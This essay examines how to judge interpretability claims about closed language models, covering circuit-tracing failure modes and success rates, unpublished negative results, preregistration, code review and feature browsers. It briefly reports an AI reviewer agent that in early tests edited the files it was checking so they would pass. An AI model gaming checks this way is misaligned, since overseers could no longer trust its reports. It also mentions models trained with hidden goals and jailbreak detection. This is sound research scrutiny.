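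The coders recorded no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, and Lin and Liu call this their robust finding. But the coders saw only the abstract and details such as the title and venue. Abstracts rarely list a paper's sections, so the coders would probably have recorded none even if several papers had one. The evidence on whether papers include such a section comes almost entirely from the first ten papers.

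Lin and Liu's coding of those ten is also open to doubt. They write that Bricken and colleagues attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but that paper mainly studied a much smaller one-layer model. This is a basic mistake, though it doesn't change any of the counts. They also record no explicit statement of assumptions for Templeton and colleagues. "Partial" would have been fairer, because Templeton and colleagues name the two hypotheses behind their method and warn that "messy feature splitting" could create illusions. Lin and Liu released their evidence for each paper, so anyone who disagrees can recode it.

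Their argument for disclosure would hold even if every count were wrong, because causal claims depend on these assumptions whether or not other papers state them. Anthropic could also test part of the assumption about dictionaries using the three Claude dictionaries it already has. Each splits the concept of San Francisco into features differently, so the team could steer with each dictionary's San Francisco features on the same prompts and report where the effects differ.

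## Check how often circuit tracing fails

Steering shows the effect of changing one feature, while circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, is meant to show how multiple features combined to produce a particular answer. In March 2025, Anthropic released two papers on circuit tracing by the same 27 people. Ameisen and colleagues explain the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, and reports that it gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method has eight steps and can fail at any of them, sometimes in ways that readers can't see.

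### Building a stand-in for the model

In one of the team's examples, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The team wanted to know whether Haiku works out "Texas" along the way or has memorized the answer.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents at layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions they write to layer $\ell$, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

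$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The team trained transcoders on Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. These are the figures for the largest transcoder on each:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 30 million | 10 million |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 21.7% | about 11.5% |
| L0 | 235 | 88 |
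| Training tokens | about 16 billion | about 3 billion |
| Same next token after substitution | Not given | 50% of selected prompts |

Haiku's transcoder has nearly twice the error, even though it has three times as many latents and uses more of them on each token. Readers can see how large this error is, but not which concepts the transcoder misses.

In the second step, the researchers replace the output of every MLP block with the transcoder's estimate and run the model. In the 18-layer model, the modified version gave the same most likely next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The researchers sampled tokens at random but kept only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" ones. The rate on ordinary text would probably be higher, since very predictable words are easier to get right.

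Ameisen and colleagues also mention a match in "~50% of cases" in their introduction, but don't name the model there. A hurried reader could assume this figure describes Haiku. Haiku has a larger reconstruction error, so it would be unwise to assume its transcoder matches as often.

### Fitting the stand-in to one prompt

Because the substituted model differs so much from the original, the team builds a corrected version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt and traces that instead.

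The third step is to freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The researchers copy these patterns from the original model's run on the same prompt. They also freeze the factors that rescale activations between layers. Freezing both makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear, so the researchers can add the effects up. But the resulting graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why it moved.

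For some prompts, the graph leaves out the most important part of how the model reached its answer. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally". The model probably looked back at that word because it followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. In another example, Haiku correctly answers a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, but the graph doesn't show how it identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found "many cases" in which this problem made their graphs "essentially useless". A careful reader can notice the problem in a published graph, but developers have little reason to publish useless graphs.

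In the fourth step, the researchers add error nodes, which restore the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate at each layer and token. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the transcoder has learned anything, because the error nodes would make the outputs match even if it had learned nothing.

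Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. When the team scrambled the letters in a request for password-stealing software and gave it to Haiku, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had activated the features behind Haiku's refusal. This failure is the easiest for readers to see because the error nodes appear on the graph.

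The fifth step is to calculate how strongly each node influences each other node. For two latents, the strength of the link is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the first latent and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting it to the second on this prompt. Only active latents appear by default, but sometimes a latent matters because it stayed off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that features for familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku confidently invents an answer, someone has to find out what switched the "can't answer" features off. The team discovered this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". Readers of a single graph wouldn't know that anything was missing.

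### Turning the graph into a diagram

The sixth step is to prune the graph. With the default settings, the researchers remove about 90% of the nodes and keep only about one link in 500. They aim to keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, a threshold they call arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, they show what happens at other settings:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
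|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score, explained below, measures how much of the graph comes from something other than error or removed nodes. Publishing the trade-off between simplicity and completeness is good practice because readers can see how much a simpler graph leaves out.

In the seventh step, the researchers label the remaining latents by hand, merge related ones into groups called supernodes, and draw the most noteworthy groups as a diagram. The Dallas diagram has boxes such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure whether their groups are coherent and left that to readers. Some groupings look generous. For example, in a prompt about Michael Jordan, one of the latents they grouped with him responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

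Labels can be wrong even in simple cases. For two-digit addition, the researchers could check a latent against all 10,000 possible problems, and they found many mistakes they had made by relying on ordinary text examples. For instance, they had thought a latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most topics can't be checked this way, and the researchers expect labels for something like refusals to be much less accurate.

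The researchers also chose not to measure whether the small diagrams are sufficient to explain the output because, they say, the diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as latents that only register that the prompt is a maths problem. This isn't a very good reason to publish no score, since they could have published a low score and fairly explained it this way. They already score pruned graphs by counting removed nodes as errors, and could do the same for the diagrams.

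### Testing the diagram

The last step is to change some features in the original model and check whether the results match the diagram. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a "Texas" step affects the answer to this prompt. The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both routes.

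The team chose its labels and groups before measuring these effects, so it could not relabel a group to fit the result. But some of the confirmations are close to automatic. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, and B excites C. Because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, inhibiting A almost has to weaken B, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The effects on C and on the output are informative, but readers should give little weight to the effect on B.

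The researchers also usually tried several layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect. This probably makes the published effects look too strong, as in the introspection experiments. The researchers also often had to push features to negative values because switching them off didn't change the answer enough.

An addition example shows why one impressive result isn't enough. Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. They report both results and warn against reading too much into the first, which would have looked like a precise confirmation if reported alone.

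In one broader test, on 20 prompts, they switched off every latent in the graph and compared the effects on other latents with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered the effects perfectly. In another, they made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Differences then built up quickly, so the predictions were reasonable a few layers downstream but much worse many layers downstream. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful on this test.

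An arrow between neighbouring layers therefore deserves more trust than a chain across most of the model. The two can look the same in a simplified diagram, so authors should state which layers are involved.

### What the replacement and completeness scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from latents and the prompt rather than from error nodes. To calculate the scores, they take the absolute value of each link's weight and rescale the weights so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. They then multiply the weights along a path to get its strength.

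The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Suppose the output draws 0.6 of its input from one latent and 0.4 from an error node, and the latent draws 0.5 of its input from the prompt and 0.5 from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Prompt → latent → output | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
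| Error → latent → output | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Error → output | 0.4 |

The replacement score is 0.3 because 70% of the influence on the output starts at an error node, even though most of the output's direct input comes from a latent that might be possible to label.

The completeness score gives partial credit. It asks what share of each node's input comes from something other than error, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that influence the output more. If $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output and $e_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, then

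$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

The output itself counts with a weight of 1, and the latent has an influence of 0.6. The score is therefore

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.6} \approx 0.56$$

A paper that reported only the completeness score would make the same graph look almost twice as good.

The two scores can also differ a lot on real prompts. The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Using a separate transcoder for each layer gives almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

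Path length probably explains much of this. If 20% of the input at every step comes from error, a two-step path keeps 64% of its strength and a four-step path keeps 41%. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Shorter paths are easier to read but may leave out steps that the model takes. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph has a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph collapses into latents at the first layer. If the original model has a similar chain, the cross-layer graph is less faithful despite its better score.

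Neither score shows whether the labels are right or why the model attended to a particular word, so a graph could score well on both and still be as uninformative as the one for Aunt Sally. The scores are most useful for ruling graphs out, and developers can publish them for every prompt without revealing anything sensitive. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 prompts and link to a small random sample of the graphs for the 18-layer model. This sample is a better basis for judging typical quality than the case studies.

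### Seven kinds of failure, without counts

Ameisen and colleagues discuss the method's limitations under seven headings:

- missing attention circuits
- reconstruction errors
- inactive latents and suppression
- graph complexity
- features at the wrong level of abstraction
- difficulty understanding circuits that apply across prompts
- unfaithful mechanisms

A latent often represents something narrower and less abstract than researchers want. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no latent that was active on all of them. A diagram with a box labelled "say 'during'" would have to combine several latents, and the next prompt might need a different combination. The problem seemed to get worse with larger transcoders, so training a bigger one may not help.

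Complexity is harder to classify as a failure, because a graph may be accurate but have too many small pathways to summarize fairly. Circuits that apply across prompts are difficult to map because latents that are never active together can still have large weights between them, so a map of all the weights is full of connections that have no effect.

This list is unusually frank, and several entries include prompts on which the method failed. But it leaves out how often each failure occurs. Researchers would need a different method if most failures came from attention, but a better dictionary might be enough if most came from missing latents.

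### What "about a quarter" means

Lindsey and colleagues deserve credit for publishing any success rate. They also write that their highlighted examples are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The success rate is still hard to use, and they say it is difficult to quantify precisely.

The paper doesn't list the prompts or give their number. If they were mostly short factual questions, the success rate for ordinary conversations is probably lower. If the team spent much of its time on prompts it expected to be difficult, the success rate for simple questions could be higher. It also isn't clear how the team counted a prompt that failed at first but worked after rewording.

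The researchers who built the method also judged the graphs, by whether the insight was "satisfying". A graph might fail this standard because the mechanism was too dull to be worth describing or, more worryingly, pass because it suggested a neat but false explanation. Lindsey and colleagues do not say whether the quarter includes graphs that looked convincing but failed a later test.

Even if the prompts had been a random sample, the uncertainty would depend on how many there were:

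| Prompts tried | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 11% to 47% |
| 100 | 25 | 18% to 34% |
| 400 | 100 | 21% to 29% |

The paper's poetry study has the same problem on a smaller scale. Before writing a line that ends in "rabbit", Haiku activates features for "rabbit" and "habit", which suggests that it plans its rhymes. The team found such features in "about half" of the poems it studied. Finding these features is a clearer criterion than satisfying insight, but if there were ten poems, the confidence interval would run from 24% to 76%. For the other half, Lindsey and colleagues also can't tell whether Haiku didn't plan the rhymes or the transcoder lacked latents for the planned words.

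Some of these qualifications may not reach a wider audience. In its public summary of the two papers, Anthropic describes the Haiku experiments as studies of simple tasks "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". Anthropic accurately says there that the method "sheds light on a part of what happens", but "representative" could suggest that the tasks are typical of what the method can explain, which Lindsey and colleagues clearly say they are not.

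The success rate matters most when someone uses circuit tracing to look for a hidden problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an investigation would find such a goal 25% of the time. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. The real detection rate could be much higher or lower. In one case study, researchers traced a hidden goal, but in a model deliberately trained to have it, so they knew what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem would justify only a "very modest update".

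### How to report failures

To get a better estimate, a developer could draw a fixed set of 100 prompts at random from a public collection of conversations and commit to reporting the result for every one, including any for which the software crashed or the graph was unreadable. To make claims about a particular ability, such as arithmetic, the developer should draw a separate set for that ability.

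The researchers should also write down what counts as success before they look at any graphs. One reasonable standard would have three parts:

- The explanation identifies an intermediate step that isn't obvious from the prompt and the answer.
- It predicts how the output will change if the researchers suppress that step, at a strength and layer they have fixed in advance.
- The prediction comes true, and suppressing a random group of equally active latents doesn't have the same effect.

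Two people should rate each graph separately, and the paper should report how often they agreed before discussing it. Mixing in fake graphs, with the labels shuffled between nodes, would also help if the raters aren't told which are fake. A 25% success rate on real graphs is less impressive if raters also find satisfying insight in 10% of the fake ones.

The report should then count the outcomes. Here is an invented example:

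| Outcome | Prompts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Explanation passed the test | 24 |
| Convincing explanation, but the test contradicted it | 9 |
| Attention did the important work | 21 |
| Too much of the graph was error | 16 |
| Too complex to summarize | 14 |
| Labels too vague or too narrow | 10 |
| A suppressed latent seemed to be responsible | 6 |

The second row is probably the most valuable. It covers the 33 explanations that looked convincing, of which 9 (27%) were wrong, with an interval of about 15% to 44%. Readers could use that rate to decide how much to trust a published graph that nobody has tested. "About a quarter" would describe the first row fairly well but leave out everything else in this report.

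According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, an experienced person usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours and needs more time for testing. At two hours per graph, two raters would need a combined 400 hours for 100 prompts, or about ten working weeks in total. That seems feasible for a team of 27, and even 50 prompts would be much better than none.

### Success rates in automated studies

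Researchers have started to automate the labelling and grouping, which makes larger samples practical. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used open-source tracing tools on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. It used GPT-5 mini to describe each latent from the text that activates it, and then to sort the latents into groups.

They first tested this on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them, which gives an interval of about 92% to 99% for the success rate. They report that in two of the three failures, the relevant latents were in the graph but GPT-5 mini missed them, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such latents. The Haiku papers don't include this kind of count.

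The 97% doesn't show that circuit tracing has become four times as reliable. Patel and colleagues knew what the intermediate step should be, and chose a type of question on which earlier work had already found such a step. GPT-5 mini also saw the question, so it could have guessed that a group for Texas would be relevant. But suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it, so the groups weren't just guesses.

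The same pipeline did much worse when the researchers didn't know what they were looking for. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and reviewed the top ten themselves. They found two interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The success rate is somewhere between two in 1,000 and two in ten, because nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs and the ten reviewed were the pipeline's best candidates. Both results came from one paper, one model and one pipeline, but they show how much a success rate depends on the prompts and on what counts as success.

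Patel and colleagues also report that the labels for arithmetic problems were too coarse to capture structure that earlier researchers had found. In a comparison on 15 graphs, the automated groups were at least roughly as interpretable as groups made by people. When a language model had to pick out which of ten latents belonged to a group, it succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups, 81% for the automated groups made from the 50 most influential latents, and 22% for random groups. This shows that the descriptions fit the groups, but a well-described group can still be irrelevant to the answer being traced.

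The blog post *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a plan for a similar sweep over every US state capital, with replacement and completeness scores for each graph and tests of causation. Reporting the results for every prompt in a fixed family makes it hard to select only the good ones.

Patel and colleagues paid about 5 to 60 cents to annotate each graph, depending on its size. At those prices, a developer could annotate 1,000 graphs for $50 to $600, then have people check a random sample.

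## Look for negative results and unreported runs

Anthropic's "about a quarter" figure covers the prompts its team tried in one project, not projects that never became papers. A team may discard dictionaries that trained badly and keep only the best one. A researcher may fail to find an expected feature and move on. A feature may detect harmful requests fairly well but do worse than a much simpler method, so nobody writes up the comparison. Sometimes a company drops a whole line of research, and outsiders notice only that the papers have stopped.

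Failures take time to write up and rarely bring much credit, and it is often hard to tell whether the idea was wrong or the experiment had a bug. But readers need to know about the failures to judge how much weight to give the published successes.

### How missing failures distort the evidence

Suppose twenty teams test a method for reading some fact from a model's activations, and the method works no better than chance. Each team asks it 100 yes-or-no questions and counts 59 or more correct answers as a success. Guessing gets that far about 4.4% of the time, close to the usual 5% threshold. At exactly 5%, the expected number of successes and the chance of at least one are

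$$20 \times 0.05 = 1 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If one of twenty teams succeeds and the other nineteen publish nothing, readers find only the positive paper. That paper may describe its own experiment accurately, but it will report an accuracy of at least 59% when the true figure is 50%. If all twenty teams had published, readers could have pooled their 2,000 answers and got an average probably within about two points of 50%.

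Real research also includes methods that work. Suppose a field tries 100 ideas, and its tests pass 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones:

| | Ideas tried | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Method works | 10 | 8 |
| Method doesn't work | 90 | 4.5 |
| Total | 100 | 12.5 |

About 36% of the published successes would then be false. Readers could allow for this if they knew about all 100 attempts, but not if they had only the dozen positive papers.

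A single company can produce the same effect by trying twenty layers or twenty dictionaries. Interpretability papers also often have no numerical threshold for a positive result, and judging results by whether they look convincing has an unknown false-positive rate.

Medical researchers can sometimes measure how many trials go unpublished. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. If there had been equal numbers of each, about two-thirds of the published trials would have been positive. Outsiders can't calculate these rates for research on closed models because they have no list of the experiments developers ran.

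### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a detailed account of a disappointing project. To find out whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task that people outside interpretability care about, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried using them to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

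They used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, an open-weight model, rather than Gemini, Google's closed model. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property from a model's activations. They compared it with classifiers that could use only one or a few latents. They expected the latent-based classifiers to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

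The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and held back another 1,014 of the same kind. A further 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of about 0.999 |
| Single best latent | Could not fit even the training data | Worse than the probe, though sometimes close |
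| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| Linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction | 0.002 below the ordinary probe | 0.048 below the ordinary probe |

A team that tested only familiar prompts could have truthfully reported that about 20 latents did nearly as well as a linear probe. The last row suggests that the dictionary had lost information about harmful intent, a loss that was also barely visible on the familiar prompts.

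Smith and colleagues also described their attempts to fix the method. Google had trained its existing dictionaries on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own chat replies. The team tried training new dictionaries on chats and fine-tuning the old ones. Both helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to the probe, and several variations on it made no significant difference. Reporting these runs, which would be easy to leave out of a paper, helps other researchers judge which fixes probably aren't worth trying. The results are also relevant to Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose training data had a similar omission.

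The dictionaries did help the team find mistakes in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before making the final comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison was a little unfair to the dictionaries.

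The team decided to make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and explore other topics, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. It cited its own results and other groups' negative findings on probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget something). It speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, but didn't call them useless. Outsiders rarely learn that a developer has moved away from a method, or why.

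Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test whether dictionaries represent concepts well. Harmful intent might not depend on just a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary might not make a classifier with few latents generalize better. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was based on several failures, and that a large gap still counted against dictionaries on a task people care about. Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether an ideal dictionary should beat a linear probe. The result is therefore good evidence about how useful dictionaries are for this task, but weaker evidence about whether the latents correspond to real concepts in the model.

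### Other failures that researchers have reported

The DeepMind result fits with a broader study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which also used open-weight models. They remarked on the "surprisingly few negative results" about dictionaries on practical tasks. Their own experience suggests that this scarcity is not because dictionaries nearly always work. In a blog post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that promising results had initially "tricked" them several times, but the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline. They described their new results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. If they had stopped at the first post, they would have given readers too favourable an impression without hiding anything.

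Developers often report failures informally. Google DeepMind published an earlier collection of short research notes, inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates, that included negative results and work that didn't yet meet the team's standard for a paper. Anthropic researchers compared dictionary latents with linear probes for detecting biology-related misuse. According to Smith and colleagues, the latents did slightly better when a classifier could use each latent's highest activation in the prompt. This method helped less in DeepMind's experiment, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it didn't consistently beat another kind of probe.

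The discussion under the DeepMind post contains two further admissions that readers of the original papers could easily miss. Marks said that searching text by meaning had been a good baseline in an "auditing game", an exercise in which teams try to discover a model's hidden objective. Marks had also helped develop a method that uses features to remove gender bias from a classifier. Simply deleting gendered words worked well on the same task, which made Marks less confident that the feature method would succeed on harder ones.

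*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), argues that this is a general problem. Negative results and failed replications are scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, where they are hard to find and may disappear. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers could post and discuss them. As an example, they cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. The platform would make posted failures easier to find, but it wouldn't show how many were never posted.

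Negative results also need careful reading. Korznikov and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their February 2026 preprint that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in their synthetic data. In the abstract of the conference version, they limited this claim to three of the four autoencoder types they tested, because the fourth, TopK, did much better.

The DeepMind, Kantamneni and Korznikov studies all used open-weight models. For closed models, several of the clearest negative findings appear in mostly positive papers. Examples include the London boroughs missing from Anthropic's largest dictionary and the compute-equivalent loss that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. These disclosures are valuable, but they don't show how many other experiments the companies ran.

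### What registration changed in other fields

In medicine, researchers register a trial by publicly stating its main outcome, ideally before collecting any data. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

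| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers nearly always publish them, whatever the result. They suspect that researchers before 2000 could measure many outcomes and emphasize whichever looked best. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 trials (48–56%) could have reported a success, about the same share as before 2000.

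The study can't show that registration caused the fall, because other things also changed. Ordinary medical care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the Institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out the explanation that later trials compared drugs with stronger alternatives, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. However, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so some were probably under way before anyone registered them. Registration could have prevented only late changes to the main outcome in those trials.

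Some psychology journals go further with registered reports, which they review and accept before the researchers have any results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 standard papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers might choose registered reports for riskier ideas, or to retest findings they already doubt. Retesting can't explain much of the gap, which stayed nearly as large when Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications.

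Posting a plan without a promise of publication may do less to prevent selective reporting. When psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that had no registration, the average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. They counted results differently from Scheel and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. A plan alone doesn't stop anyone from abandoning a study that fails. A developer usually has no journal to hold it to publishing, so when it registers an experiment, it should also commit to publishing the result.

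### Exploration needs a log, and tests need a plan

Interpretability researchers can reasonably object that much of their work is exploratory. Nobody can register a hypothesis about a feature before finding it, and a rigid plan could discourage someone from following up a surprising result.

For exploratory work, a log of attempts is enough. It would list each dictionary, search and group of prompts with the date and result, including failed attempts, and wouldn't require any predictions. Registering predictions in advance becomes useful once researchers have a specific claim they want others to believe.

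Suppose a researcher looks at 300 latents, steers with 12 of them, and finds one that seems to make the model write insecure code. The researcher logs both numbers, then registers a test of that latent: 200 new coding prompts, a steering strength of twice the latent's maximum, a random direction as a control, and a rule for deciding which code is insecure. The researcher publishes the result even if the effect disappears. If the effect holds up, the original search doesn't matter much, because the new prompts played no part in choosing the latent.

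Registered reports already leave room for discoveries. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that authors can add exploratory analyses after collecting their data. They only have to keep a "clear distinction" between these and the planned analyses, as *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* puts it.

A developer that wants to keep a plan private can publish the plan's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is edited. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that it existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since. But a developer could register twenty plans this way and reveal only the one that worked, so it should also state how many it has registered and release them all by a fixed date.

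Publishing a log of experiments would be a real improvement, even though outsiders can't confirm that it is complete and people will forget to record some of the ideas they tried for an afternoon. A developer can stay silent about its failures without saying anything false. But if it ran 60 experiments and published a supposedly complete log of 12, it would be making a false claim, which employees, former employees and auditors could recognize as a lie.

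### What code and run records reveal

A published write-up may omit choices that are visible in the code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reviews interpretability research by reading and running the code. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 from repositories written by people. Three of the researchers also reviewed the projects with the same checklists, one person per project.

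The human reviewers found 87 problems. The AI reviewer found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans missed. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, although many failures were ordinary technical problems, such as missing software packages. The standard was also strict, because the AI reviewer ran three times and a failure in any run counted.

Some of the problems are close to the kinds of selective reporting that matter for closed models:

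- One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms. Its code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The full dataset gave 0.72, so the omission didn't flatter the result, but readers had no way to know about it.
- In another AI-written project, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as removing random parts of the model.
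- A human-written repository had no code for two of the analyses in its paper, including a test of whether attacks could undo the method. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, but nobody could rerun them from the repository.

Reading the code can also clear researchers of suspicion. A human reviewer criticized one project for switching to a different model without justification. The code showed that the project switched only when the first model failed to load.

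Bai and colleagues then tested how much the AI reviewer depended on this access. With the full project, it agreed with the human reviewers more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when it could read only the final report, or could read the code but not run it. Without the ability to run code, it tended to fail projects too readily, so the lower figure doesn't mean that it overlooked more than half of the problems. In early tests, it also sometimes edited the files it was supposed to be checking so that they would pass.

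For closed models, publishing the code may not be enough. Outsiders could spot a line that selects the first 20 examples, but they couldn't run the code on Claude or GPT-4. The developer would have to let an outside reviewer run it, or at least release the records of its own runs. Even then, a reviewer sees only the projects the developer hands over. None of the 30 repositories could have revealed a project that its authors had dropped, so the log needs to cover the whole research programme rather than one paper at a time.

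## Use public feature browsers, and know their limits

Outsiders can't run code on a closed model, but they can open a feature browser, a public web page that shows text on which a latent activates. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published feature browsers. Readers can use them to check a latent's label against many more examples than a paper has room for, but only for the latents and text that the developer chose to include.

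### What the developers have published

| Model | Latents readers can open | How readers reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer model | All latents in 90 dictionaries | Lists, a map, and 25 annotated texts |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Number not stated; the three dictionaries have 38.8 million | Links in the paper and a map of related features |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Those in the published graphs, plus a random sample of 50; the largest dictionary has 30 million | Attribution graphs for prompts the researchers chose |
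| GPT-4 | 65,536 of about 16 million | A home page of selected features, or a random button |

The browser for the one-layer model is the most complete. For every latent, Bricken and colleagues show activating text and the latent's effect on the model's next-token predictions. They also show 25 texts and list every latent that is active on each token, so readers can also see where a latent is inactive. If one of the texts mentions a bridge and the bridge latent isn't active there, the reader has found an example the latent fails to detect. But 25 texts won't contain many examples of anything rare.

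For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues link each feature's number to a page showing its strongest examples and random draws from each band of activation. An appendix lists about 90 more features that might matter for safety, with short descriptions mostly written by Claude. According to the paper, the visualizations worked for millions of features, so the team could probably have published pages for a large random sample. Without such a sample, most readers will start from features that somebody at Anthropic found interesting.

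The Haiku pages are organized by prompt. Ameisen and colleagues let readers hover over a box in a diagram to see the latents inside it and what each responds to. This works well for checking whether the latents in a group belong together, but it is a poor guide to what a typical latent looks like, because the pages show only latents that influenced the answer to a chosen prompt.

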